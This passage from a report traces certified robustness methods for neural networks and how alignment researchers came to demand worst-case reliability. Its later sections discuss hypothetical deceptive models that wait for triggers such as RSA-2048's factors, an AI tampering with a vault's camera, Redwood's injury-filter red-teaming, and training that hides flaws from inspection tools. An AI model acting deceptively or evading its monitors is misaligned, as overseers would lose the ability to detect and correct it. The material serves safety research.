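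The time needed for a proof also rose steeply with the size of the set. For one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 leave the advice the same, and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. By 2019, according to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods had reached networks with about 100,000 activations, but only if training had restricted what those networks could express.

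### Bounds by relaxation

A faster approach is to compute a simple region that contains every output the network could produce from the allowed inputs, and probably some outputs it could not. If no point in this region is a failure, the network is safe for those inputs. If the region contains a failure, an allowed input might or might not cause it, so the method returns no certificate.

Interval bound propagation, which Gowal and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the simplest version. It records the lowest and highest possible value of each number in the network, one layer at a time. Take a tiny network that computes

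y = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a − b)

The attacker can set a and b anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, and the label stays correct as long as y is above 1.7. The interval method reasons as follows:

- a + b lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and so does ReLU(a + b).
- a − b lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so ReLU(a − b) lies between 0 and 0.2.
- y is therefore at least 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6.

Since 1.6 is below 1.7, the network gets no certificate, although it is safe. If a is no larger than b, the second ReLU is off and y = a + b, which is at least 1.8. If a is larger than b, then y = (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, which is also at least 1.8. The interval method got 1.6 by combining the lowest value of a + b, which requires a = 0.9, with the highest value of a − b, which requires a = 1.1. It tracked the range of each quantity separately and ignored that both depend on a.

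An exact verifier would find the true minimum of 1.8 by dividing the problem into the two cases above. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, took a middle course. Their method replaces an uncertain ReLU with the region between its graph and a straight line above it. In the example, where z = a − b lies between −0.2 and 0.2, that line is (z + 0.2)/2. Substituting it for the second ReLU gives

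y ≥ (a + b) − (a − b + 0.2)/2 = 0.5a + 1.5b − 0.1 ≥ 1.7

This removes half of the error but still doesn't quite prove that y stays above 1.7. In a deep network, each layer starts from the previous layer's enlarged ranges, so the errors build up.

Designers can reduce this problem by training a network to have good bounds. Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so any improvement in the bound is provable, whereas adversarial training lowers the loss under attack. Wong and Kolter trained networks this way, and Cohen and colleagues credit Raghunathan and colleagues with another early method that combined training and certification.

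One might expect tighter bounds to train better networks, but interval bounds, which are among the loosest, have worked best. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite earlier research that explains this by the shape of the training objective, which tighter bounds make discontinuous and harder to optimize. Most recent methods mix the two kinds of training. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimizes

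w × (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − w) × (loss under attack)

where a higher weight w makes the network easier to certify and usually less accurate. A slower exact verifier then checks the finished network.

Researchers can also bound the sensitivity of a whole network at once. A network's Lipschitz constant, K, is the most its scores can change per unit of change in the input. If the top label leads the runner-up by a margin m, no input change smaller than m / (√2 × K) in Euclidean distance can reverse their order. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound that can be used in place of K, but for an ordinary network this bound is usually so large that the certified distance is too small to be useful. Designers therefore build every layer to have a constant of at most 1. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin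 of 10.2, which dropped to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with K = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, and computing it took no more work than classifying the image.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues certified robustness without analyzing the network's internals. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, has an ordinary network classify them, and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to this vote, not to the network itself. Lecuyer and colleagues had proposed the idea and Li and colleagues had improved it, but both groups proved smaller guarantees than the method allows.

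Suppose the noise has standard deviation s at each pixel, and the network classifies a share p of the noisy copies as "cat". An attacker then shifts the image by a distance d, which shifts all the noisy copies with it. The number of "cat" answers lost depends on the network, so the proof must cover the worst network consistent with p. In that network, a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift separates the "cat" copies from the rest, which lie on the side the attacker is moving toward.

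Only the position along the direction of the shift now matters, and it follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of this function. For a share p of the copies to fall on the "cat" side, the boundary must be at a distance of s × Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image. The shift brings the image closer to the boundary by d, so the share of "cat" answers falls to

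Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/s )

With two labels, "cat" wins the vote as long as this share is above one half, which means that the expression inside the outer brackets is positive. It follows that

certified radius = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. If p is 0.9, the radius drops to about 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone, because the network with the flat boundary would change its answer beyond this radius.

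The proof assumes nothing about the network's design or size, so smoothing was the first certified defense to work on full-size ImageNet photographs. But nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image, and accepted up to a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Even if every copy gets the same answer, certifying a radius of four times the noise level takes about 100,000 copies. An attacker within the certified radius can also make the vote so close that the system declines to answer, although it will very rarely answer wrongly.

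Noise makes the certified radius larger but hides detail in the picture. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier labeled 67% of unaltered images correctly with s = 0.25, 57% with s = 0.5 and 44% with s = 1. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), whose authors include Carlini and Tramèr, reduced this loss of accuracy by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before passing the picture to an ordinary classifier. Its certified results were the best at the time for Euclidean radii up to 2 on ImageNet and up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. But the image generator sometimes adds content that wasn't in the original picture. Jang and Kim (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, used the classifier's confidence to spot such images during training, and improved on earlier methods of this kind at every radius.

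### Certified accuracy compared with heuristic robustness

The table below compares certified results with accuracy under attack at the same limit, where a comparable figure exists. The per-pixel results come mainly from Melis and colleagues. The results for networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), and the CIFAR-10 figure for smoothing comes from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023). Most Euclidean results have no matching figure for accuracy under attack because research on certified and heuristic robustness uses different limits. According to *VanillaBench*, the RobustBench leaderboard ranks ImageNet models only by a per-pixel limit of 4/255, while certified results on ImageNet generally use Euclidean distance.

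| Dataset and limit | Certified method | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images | Heuristic robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per pixel | Interval bounds (2018 method, retuned in 2025) | 56.0% | 67.5% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per pixel | AD-CERT (2026) | 65.1% | 79.2% | 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | Interval bounds (2018 method, retuned in 2025) | 35.3% | 48.5% | 42.0%; best network about 74% |
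| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | SortNet (2022) | 40.4% | 54.8% | 42.0%; best network about 74% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | AD-CERT (2026) | 35.8% | 53.7% | 42.0%; best network about 74% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.14 | Cayley layers (2021) | 61.4% | 74.6% | – |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.14 | LipNeXt (2026) | 81.7% | 92.7% | – |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.25 | Smoothing (2019) | 61% | 75% | – |
| ImageNet, Euclidean 0.14 | LipNeXt (2026) | 41.2% | 57.0% | – |
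| ImageNet, Euclidean 0.5 | Smoothing (2019) | 49% | 67% | – |
| ImageNet, Euclidean 1 | Smoothing (2019) | 37% | 57% | – |
| ImageNet, Euclidean 1 | LipNeXt (2026) | 22.4% | 41.0% | – |

At 8/255, the best heuristic network keeps about twice the accuracy of AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues' own method. Their experiments help separate the causes. They trained two networks of the same seven-layer design, one adversarially and one to be certifiable. The adversarially trained network labeled 73.6% of unaltered images correctly and 42.0% under AutoAttack, but a leading exact verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, failed to certify any of the first ten it tried. The certifiable network scored 53.7% on unaltered images, 36.7% under AutoAttack and 35.8% with certificates.

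In the certifiable network, the results of the attack and the proof differ by less than one percentage point, so the proof now misses little of the network's robustness. But training has to find a network simple enough for the bounds to be tight, and such a network is worse at the task itself, in this case by 20 points on unaltered images. Cohen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which networks trained with an early relaxation method ended up with many weights at exactly zero.

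Certification directly accounts for about 6 points of the gap at 8/255, from 42.0% to 35.8%. The other 32 points separate the small adversarially trained network from the best heuristic one. Brau and colleagues report that the best heuristic network trained on 300 million generated images and used more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. Certified networks also benefit from generated images, but verification takes enough computing time to discourage large designs. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) used the same seven-layer design, which is standard in this research. Checking the networks selected for one training method on CIFAR-10 took between 1,300 and 1,600 hours at a perturbation limit of 2/255. A shorter time limit per image cut this to a little over 200 hours with almost no effect on the results.

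Kaulen and colleagues also tuned old and new methods equally carefully to test how much the methods had improved. At 8/255, they found only marginal gains since interval training began. Researchers had also commonly chosen their settings using the test images, which inflated the published results. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images, every method did worse. SortNet, a specialized design, is the main exception to the stagnation at 8/255. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) raised SortNet's certified accuracy to 41.8% by adding generated images.

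Progress has been faster at smaller limits, as the table shows for 2/255. Networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant have also recently begun to benefit from size. LipNeXt reached its 81.7% on CIFAR-10 using 512 million parameters and generated training images. Without those images, a version half the size reached 73.2%. On ImageNet at a Euclidean distance of 1, Hu and colleagues scaled the design to two billion parameters and reached 22.4%, while the earlier network of this type in their comparison reached 14.2%. Cohen and colleagues had reached 37% at the same distance with smoothing in 2019, but smoothing has a small chance of error and takes a lot of computation for each image.

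The transformer design behind today's language models is a further obstacle. Transformers rely on attention, in which the input determines how strongly its parts influence one another. Brau and colleagues explain that this makes the network's sensitivity unbounded, so standard attention has no Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built substitutes that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of conventional image networks.

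### Where certificates fail or do not apply

A certificate for small pixel changes gives no protection against a rotated image or a sticker on the object. The certificate also shows only that a label is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently mistakes a truck for a ship, a certificate guarantees the same mistake on every image within the certified range. Certified accuracy excludes such cases because the test images have known labels, but a deployed classifier has no correct label to compare with.

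Software can also issue a false certificate, because the proofs above assume exact arithmetic and computers round almost every result. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues added checks on the accumulated error but acknowledged that these did not guarantee a correct answer. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that an attacker can exploit rounding errors. They searched systematically for inputs that contradicted an exact verifier's claims, and they constructed networks that made a relaxation-based verifier give wrong results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines the verification of deployed networks, where the order in which a machine adds rounded numbers can also change the total.

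Some errors in certifiers are larger than rounding errors. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues, while writing a certifier with a machine-checked proof of its correctness, found exploitable flaws in the standard code for an earlier method, GloRo. In one demonstration, a network appeared to have certificates for 98.42% of MNIST digits at a Euclidean distance of 1.58, although there were many adversarial examples within that distance. Brau and colleagues also warn that a common way of estimating Lipschitz constants approaches the true value from below, so stopping the calculation early makes the estimate of K too small and the certified radius too large. The theorems still hold, but these failures mean that an adversary can attack the verifier as well as the network.

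Even a correct verifier can only check a property that someone has written down. In the collision-avoidance study, Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be a network's worst-rated advice when the other aircraft was distant and much slower, but Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. They later judged this behavior acceptable, because the networks were strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, which might have been to turn. The error was therefore in the written property. Another counterexample did expose a real fault in a network. Its output disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace, which supplied a standard of correct behavior.

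The requirement that no small pixel change may alter the label is unusually easy to write down because it needs no definition of a cat. It requires only that the network give nearby images the same label it gave the original. This works because a change too small to see almost never turns a cat into something else. Text has no equally safe rule, since adding the word "not" to an instruction should often change the response. Brau and colleagues report a method that certifies text classifiers against a limited number of edits, but stability under edits is a much weaker property than good behavior.

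To certify that an AI system never acts harmfully, someone would have to define harm in terms of the system's inputs and outputs and describe every situation in which the guarantee should hold. No formula comparable to a pixel limit exists for either task. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed ways to verify a model without a full specification, and others hope that mechanistic explanations, which describe how a model's weights and computation produce its behavior, could serve as a weaker substitute for proof.

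## How alignment theorists came to demand worst-case reliability

Christiano, then at OpenAI, made these proposals in February 2018, in a post about AI systems whose failures could do irreversible damage. He argued that good average performance on the training data is not enough for such systems, and that they should never fail too badly, even in unfamiliar situations or with small probability. This is a worst-case standard, which requires a method to work in every plausible situation, not only typical ones. Christiano called the difficulty of meeting it one of the most likely reasons alignment might prove impossible for systems built with familiar machine-learning methods.

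He made the task easier by considering only malign failures, not ordinary mistakes. He also assumed an overseer much smarter than the model, who could recognize a malign failure from the input and output. He hoped to create this overseer through "amplification", in which a person works with AI assistants to make better judgments than they could alone. The goal was then a model that never gives an output this overseer would call catastrophic.

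### Three routes to a reliable model

One route was adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that lead to catastrophe and the model trains on what the adversary finds. Christiano's examples were Goodfellow and colleagues' paper on the fast gradient sign method and a follow-up that applied adversarial training to ImageNet. But the adversary will miss some failures. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. About a year of searching would then find the first 24 failures, and a thousand times as much searching would add only ten more. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so it would eventually trigger failures the adversary had not found.

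For verification, he cited Reluplex and the early certified defense by Raghunathan and colleagues. He thought the computation required might be manageable if training made the model easier to verify and the model could satisfy the property by a comfortable margin. The lack of a specification looked like a worse obstacle, and he had only two partial answers. Developers could use a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the specification and verify a faster, usable model against it. Or they could do without a specification and give the adversary extra moves that no real attacker has, much as relaxation methods for image classifiers allow for outputs that the network could never produce. If the adversary still found no catastrophe, that would be evidence that no real input causes one, though the evidence would be more statistical than an ordinary certificate.

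The last route was transparency, Christiano's word for what this report calls model inspection. His examples were *Feature Visualization* and an earlier paper on visualizing what image networks respond to. He illustrated the idea with aliens who simulate human evolution to obtain a mathematician. They take some people out of the simulation and train them on alien math problems. These people solve whatever they are given in behavioral tests, especially after the aliens have removed those who fail. By looking inside their heads, the aliens might discover that these people work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

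Christiano argued that inspection could catch malign failures because gradient descent makes a part of a network competent only if that part affects the network's results during training. A malign failure takes competence, so it has to use parts of the network that also run in training, where conditions happen to keep them harmless. If a model would act against its overseers under some condition, then in some sense it must be checking for that condition all along. An inspector could therefore study the model at work on real training data, without considering every possible input. The argument does not cover the mistakes that attackers had found in image classifiers, because a misclassification takes no competence, and Christiano thought inspection had much better prospects against malign failures than against such mistakes. He also called the argument extremely subtle, and warned that repeatedly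 training away the failures an inspector can understand might leave only failures that nobody can understand.

An online forum republished the post about a year later, and an early commenter there thought the three routes were useful but doubted that any of them could give a guarantee. In the commenter's view, an adversary would have to find every way the model could fail. Verification normally requires fast, unlimited access to a specification, while a human overseer is slow and expensive to consult. Transparency might add safety, but nobody could guarantee that the tools would reveal every possible failure in a form people understand. The commenter also read Christiano as assuming that models can't behave intelligently outside the situations they trained on. Christiano answered that he meant only that intelligent machinery must have done something useful in training, and the commenter accepted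 this. But the objection about guarantees remained, because Christiano had given a reason to expect traces of a malign failure in the computation without giving one to expect that an inspector would recognize them.

### Searching for descriptions of failures

Evan Hubinger, working at OpenAI with Christiano as his mentor, developed the adversarial approach further in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). He replaced "never catastrophic" with a broader requirement called acceptability, which Christiano had proposed. Under a useful definition of acceptability, developers could be satisfied with a model that always behaves acceptably and performs well on average, and requiring acceptable behavior would not make a hard task much harder. Making an honest mistake and doing nothing of interest are both acceptable.

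The hardest case for ordinary adversarial training is a model that behaves well until it detects evidence that training is over. Christiano's example of such evidence is the factorization of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that was published as a code-breaking challenge and that nobody had factored. A model can check a proposed factorization with one multiplication, but an adversary can't produce the correct one during training. The model would therefore pass every test, and might misbehave years later when someone published the factors. A simpler model of this kind would misbehave when its input contained a date later than any in the training data.

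Christiano's solution was to relax the adversary's job. The adversary may describe an input without producing it, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. Some limit is necessary, because a description such as "whatever would make this model want to kill everyone" asks the model to behave well in a situation defined by its behaving badly. Hubinger suggested weighting each description D by how likely it is to come true:

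risk in use ≈ max over D of [ P(D is true of an input) × P(model behaves unacceptably, given D) ]

If one input in 10,000 fits a description, and the model misbehaves on half of those inputs, the overall risk of misbehavior is at least 1 in 20,000. The overseer has to estimate how often the model misbehaves on such inputs without seeing its response to any of them, which requires some understanding of how the model works.

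Hubinger also worked out how far testing alone can go. Suppose a model misbehaves at random, with the same unknown probability at every step, and that every value of this probability was equally likely beforehand. After n steps of training without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in m steps of use is

m / (n + m + 1)

If a model completes a million training steps without a failure, the risk of a failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 steps of use and about 50% over the next million. These figures assume that the model cannot tell training from use, but a deceptive model would try to detect the difference.

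Hubinger concluded that transparency was the core problem and that his proposal had little chance of working without a good enough method for it. The overseer would have to know more about the model than the model knows about itself, using tools that still work when the model tries to deceive them. The overseer starts out uncertain and approves a model only once it is confident that it would have noticed any unacceptable behavior. As with robustness certificates, a model may be acceptable even if nobody can verify that it is, so developers need to find one that is competitive, acceptable and transparent enough to check. Hubinger considered this the hardest of his conditions.

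### Looking for a plausible story of failure

By 2021 the worst-case standard had become a research method. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) described his work as alternating between inventing an alignment method and inventing a plausible story about how it fails. He wanted to rule out "egregious misalignment", in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists correction. One plausible story was enough for him to reject a method, even if the events in it were unlikely.

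Christiano conceded that this bar might be impossibly high, but thought it could make research easier in some ways. A researcher can often think of one way for a method to fail much faster than they can find out how it behaves in practice. They can also test it on extremely simple cases, since a method that works in every case must work in those too. He put the chance of finding a method without a plausible failure story at 25% to 50%. Even then, he expected only convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a flaw, not a proof of safety. The result would be what research on image defenses calls a heuristic defense, one that had withstood a long series of mostly theoretical adaptive attacks.

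The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, used this method in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report on a problem close to model inspection. The report describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI system operates machinery that protects a diamond. The system uses a prediction model to predict what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The prediction model must take the tampering into account to predict the video correctly, so its internal computation should contain information about what happened. The researchers wanted to train a "reporter", an added part of the network that reads this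 computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

They developed their ideas as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who looks for a case in which it fails. In the opening round, the builder trains the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, and hopes it will also answer honestly about scenes people can't follow. The breaker then chooses how the prediction model works inside. In this round, the model uses a Bayesian network, a set of variables connected by probabilities, and people use a different one. The model might record what occupies each point in space, while a person thinks about whether the diamond is in the room or in a robber's bag.

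The builder says that in this case the reporter should learn to translate between the two networks. It would search the model's map of space for the diamond and convert the location into human terms. The breaker answers with a different reporter, the "human simulator", which takes the actions and the predicted video and works out what a person watching would believe. Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so the training data don't favor the translator. If the people who label the data ever make a mistake, training favors the human simulator, because the simulator copies the mistake. Once the vault's AI finds a form of tampering that no person would notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe.

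The builder can object that the breaker's case is implausible, but not just because it has a low probability. Christiano and colleagues did not expect a real network to reason as neatly as this one, but they argued that some of its reasoning might be similar, and that a method that fails in a simple case is unlikely to work in a messier one. In the next round, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results truthfully. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer now gets some answers wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that makes the best possible inferences using human concepts. It would catch any trick a human operator could devise, but could miss one that depends on physics nobody understands.

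The reporter, an inspection tool, fails here without anyone attacking it. The attack comes later from the vault's AI, which searches for actions whose results look good. If the reporter merely imitates human beliefs, that search will favor actions that fool it. Christiano and colleagues focused on such cases because they feared a method that worked for human-level AI could stop working soon afterward, leaving too little time to develop another. The Alignment Research Center later pursued a more quantitative goal, which *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes as estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe.

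### Several reasons to assume the worst

A worst-case assumption can be a prediction or a choice about what to work on. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris, who worked at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, distinguished several reasons for making such assumptions that he thought people often confused.

The most direct reason to expect the worst is that something is optimizing against you. If ten people check a misaligned AI system's plans for hidden traps, the system will probably find a trap they miss. The rarity of harmful plans is no reassurance, because the system is searching for them. For the same reason, a model's performance under random noise was a poor guide to its performance on adversarial examples.

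A different reason for worst-case thinking is that most of the available options are bad. Shlegeris thought alignment researchers often confused this with being optimized against, and said he had recently done so himself. Some theorists argue that training could produce many more kinds of deceptive model than of reliably aligned model. But gradient descent does not search for deceptive models, so the outcome depends on how common each kind is. If half of the models it might find were aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one would be 50%. A rare model that could deceive every test does no harm unless training produces it. Inspection tools therefore call for worst-case thinking when a misaligned model has the ability and motive to evade them, but not merely because some network would fool them.

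Researchers may also assume the worst because they want a general solution. Cryptographers design systems for private communication as if an eavesdropper reads every message. This is usually false, but a system that works under that assumption also works when there is no eavesdropper. Shlegeris gave the example of researchers who develop schemes for relaxed adversarial training on the assumption that they will have no interpretability tools. They do so to find an alternative to the tools, not because they expect to lack them, so a proposal that avoids inspection tools is not evidence that its designer expects them to fail. Hubinger's version of the scheme, by contrast, depends on transparency.

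Another reason concerns where research is most useful. Suppose the chance p of avoiding catastrophe follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as alignment research progresses. A little extra research then raises p in proportion to p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. The same work therefore raises p about 25 times as much at 50% as at either extreme. So researchers who think catastrophe is unlikely should prepare for situations worse than they expect, and those who think it is likely should prepare for better ones.

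Shlegeris added that many individually unlikely failures can amount to a serious risk. For example, a terrorist might infiltrate the team that labels training data, and he guessed that about a hundred scenarios were as plausible as that one. If each independently had a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 63%. His last reason was that people generally plan too optimistically.

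For cases where a system is optimizing against its overseers, Shlegeris endorsed the "security mindset" that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had urged on alignment researchers. The term comes from computer security. A commenter on *My research methodology* contrasted it with ordinary paranoia. A paranoid designer tries hard to imagine ways a system could fail, and stops when none are left. A designer with a security mindset also wants a positive argument that the system will not fail, built from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true. This resembles the difference between a heuristic defense and a certificate. Christiano replied that his standard was close to ordinary paranoia, and that a positive argument was a further step.

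Quintin Pope disputes the comparison with security in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He argues that most fields, including raising children, manage without a security mindset, and that machine-learning systems in training do not face adversaries the way computer systems do. This is a good objection to treating gradient descent as an attacker, and Shlegeris made the same point. It has less force if the model itself becomes the adversary, which depends on what training produces.

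### Redwood Research's injury filter

Redwood Research tried to meet the worst-case standard with a real model. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote one more, which must not introduce a physical injury to any character. A separate classifier rejected proposed sentences that seemed to describe an injury. The researchers defined a catastrophic failure as an injury that the classifier let through.

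The researchers first trained the classifier, a language model with 304 million parameters, on 166,210 passages from fan fiction with machine-written continuations. Contractors had labeled these passages. The researchers then ran three rounds of attacks, and after each round they trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples designed to fool the classifier, and another language model, GPT-3, paraphrased such examples to produce 12,514 more. For the last round, the researchers built a tool that used the gradient to highlight the words that most influenced the classifier's score, and suggested replacements that would lower it. Contractors used this tool to produce another 4,904 examples. These counts include some passages that turned out to be harmless.

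They also made the filter extremely cautious. The final classifier rejected any sentence it rated more than 0.18% likely to describe an injury. This excluded about a quarter of harmless sentences but hardly affected the quality of the stories. Readers who compared filtered and unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no measurable difference. Both the original classifier and the final one missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in a test set of about 100,000 passages. At that rate, someone sampling passages at random would have to label around 50,000 of them to find one failure. Contractors trying to cause failures still succeeded after adversarial training, but took about twice as long. The average time to find one rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without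 it.

The remaining failures seemed less blatant to the researcher who rated them. In the worst of ten examples that fooled the original classifier, a character had lost their only hand. The worst of ten that fooled the final classifier only implied that someone's father had died earlier. But contractors had little reason to look for more blatant failures, since any injury that passed the filter counted as a success. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more direct injuries.

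Ziegler told Daniel Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022) that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped to add several nines of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.999%. Ziegler linked the team's two kinds of measurement to two strategies a deceptive model could use. It could wait for a clear sign that training was over, which is why the researchers tested unusual inputs. It could also misbehave at random, but so rarely that it would probably get through training unnoticed, which is why they measured the failure rate on ordinary inputs.

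Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) gives a harsher assessment. The team wrote that it had fallen well short of its aim and that it regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. One researcher took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of describing an injury, so it passed the filter.

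The team suspected that much of the apparent gain came from recognizing telltale signs of the contractors' examples. Mądry and colleagues had seen something similar in image networks trained on single-step attacks. The classifier had also learned little from the adversarial examples. With an ordinary cutoff of 50%, it would have passed more than 99% of a separate set of the contractors' rewrites, most of which described injuries. Because the researchers had updated the model only once while using their strongest tool, contractors could repeat the same tricks. The team concluded that a project that made many mistakes would not easily achieve robustness, but it did not take the result as evidence that adversarial training must fail.

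The team also decided that it had chosen the wrong kind of catastrophe. A classifier that overlooks an injury has usually just misunderstood the story, which is a mistake rather than malign behavior. The experiment therefore did not test Christiano's hope that malign behavior would be easier to exclude. The team wrote that it could instead have trained the story-writing model to avoid vivid descriptions of injury. Writing such a description takes some skill, and a model could avoid the failure by not writing one. For its next experiments, the team chose simpler tasks that a computer could check.

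### Documented and inferred influence

Research on adversarial examples supplied alignment theorists with methods. Christiano's 2018 post drew its examples of adversarial training and verification from four papers in that field, and mainly borrowed the field's techniques for making models robust. None of the four papers broke other people's defenses, and Athalye and colleagues' study of the ICLR defenses appeared the same month as the post. Ziegler and colleagues, whose project Christiano had proposed, cite a later version of his post, along with Goodfellow and colleagues' paper and a study of the dangers of testing against weak attacks.

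*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, September 2018) connects the two groups directly, because Goodfellow and Christiano are both among its six authors. The paper proposed a contest in which a model must tell birds from bicycles and may abstain when unsure. Attackers could see the model's weights and submit any image, as long as human judges agreed unanimously on what it showed. One confident mistake would defeat a defense, and the first defense to survive for 90 days would win a large prize. To prevent a model from abstaining every time, the rules required it to label at least 80% of a set of ordinary images correctly.

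This goal is close to the one in Christiano's post. A model may be cautious or unhelpful, but it must never make the forbidden kind of error on any input. Brown and colleagues, with Christiano as a coauthor, cited Athalye and colleagues' work on broken defenses in support of letting attackers see everything. They acknowledged the field's limited progress but explicitly rejected the conclusion that robustness to arbitrary inputs was out of reach. Ziegler and colleagues later cited Brown and colleagues' paper when they allowed attacks of any form on their injury filter.

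The two groups had other contacts. Jonathan Uesato, lead author of the study on weak attacks, commented on drafts of the contest paper and the Redwood paper, and Christiano and colleagues thank him for discussions about eliciting latent knowledge. These acknowledgments don't show which ideas passed between the two fields.

Yudkowsky used adversarial examples to argue for pessimism. In a 2018 exchange with Christiano, he predicted that gradient descent would always leave "weird squiggles" in what a network learns, like those that adversarial examples expose. He thought a powerful intelligence could find them and that more computing power alone would not remove them. Christiano, however, guessed that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. The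 best image networks have become much more robust since then, but attacks still often fool them, so neither prediction has been settled. The exchange is the clearest documented case of adversarial examples shaping a theorist's general expectations, but it was about what networks learn, not whether inspection tools would still work under optimization.

Alignment theorists usually cited precedents other than adversarial examples for the worst-case standard. Christiano compared his method with theoretical computer science, where a researcher might test an algorithm on an awkward network of two dense clusters joined by only two links. He also compared it with early cryptography, where, before anyone had defined secrecy precisely, people told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret. Shlegeris referred to cryptographers and to Yudkowsky's security mindset. In the 2018 post, Christiano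 wrote that AI safety researchers had long been extremely pessimistic about reliability. He thought this was partly because they imagined models much smarter than their overseers, a reason that does not depend on image classifiers.

The claim that the broken defenses led theorists to distrust inspection tools is therefore only an inference. The timing fits, some of the same people were involved, and the builder-and-breaker game resembles the contest between defenses and adaptive attacks. But research on adversarial examples grew partly out of computer security, beginning with work on spam filters, so adversarial-examples researchers and alignment theorists could both have learned from security to assume a capable attacker. Hubinger's demand for tools that withstand deception follows from his worry about deceptive models, and Christiano's warning about transparency follows from an argument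 about selection.

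## What happens when a model is optimized against an inspection tool

Christiano gave his 2018 warning about selection while discussing what developers should do after inspection reveals a possible failure. They could construct examples of the situation that would cause the failure and train the model to behave well on them. He thought this would demand much more of the tools than just looking at the model, because after many rounds the only failures left might be ones nobody can understand. He wrote that developers with any doubts about their tools should treat one potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

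Yudkowsky made a similar argument in "AGI Ruin" (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In item 27, he argued that training a model against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" partly makes the model's thoughts more aligned and partly makes its unaligned thoughts harder to detect. He concluded that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He did not estimate the size of either effect in that item, and he mentioned neither experiments nor adversarial examples.

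Christiano's version requires only a process that removes some failures and misses others. Yudkowsky's version adds that training can change the thoughts themselves, so that the detector misses a flaw it once caught. In both versions the process removes some real flaws, so whether the result is safer depends on how many flaws the process removes, how many it hides, and what the developers would have done without it.

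### Three kinds of pressure

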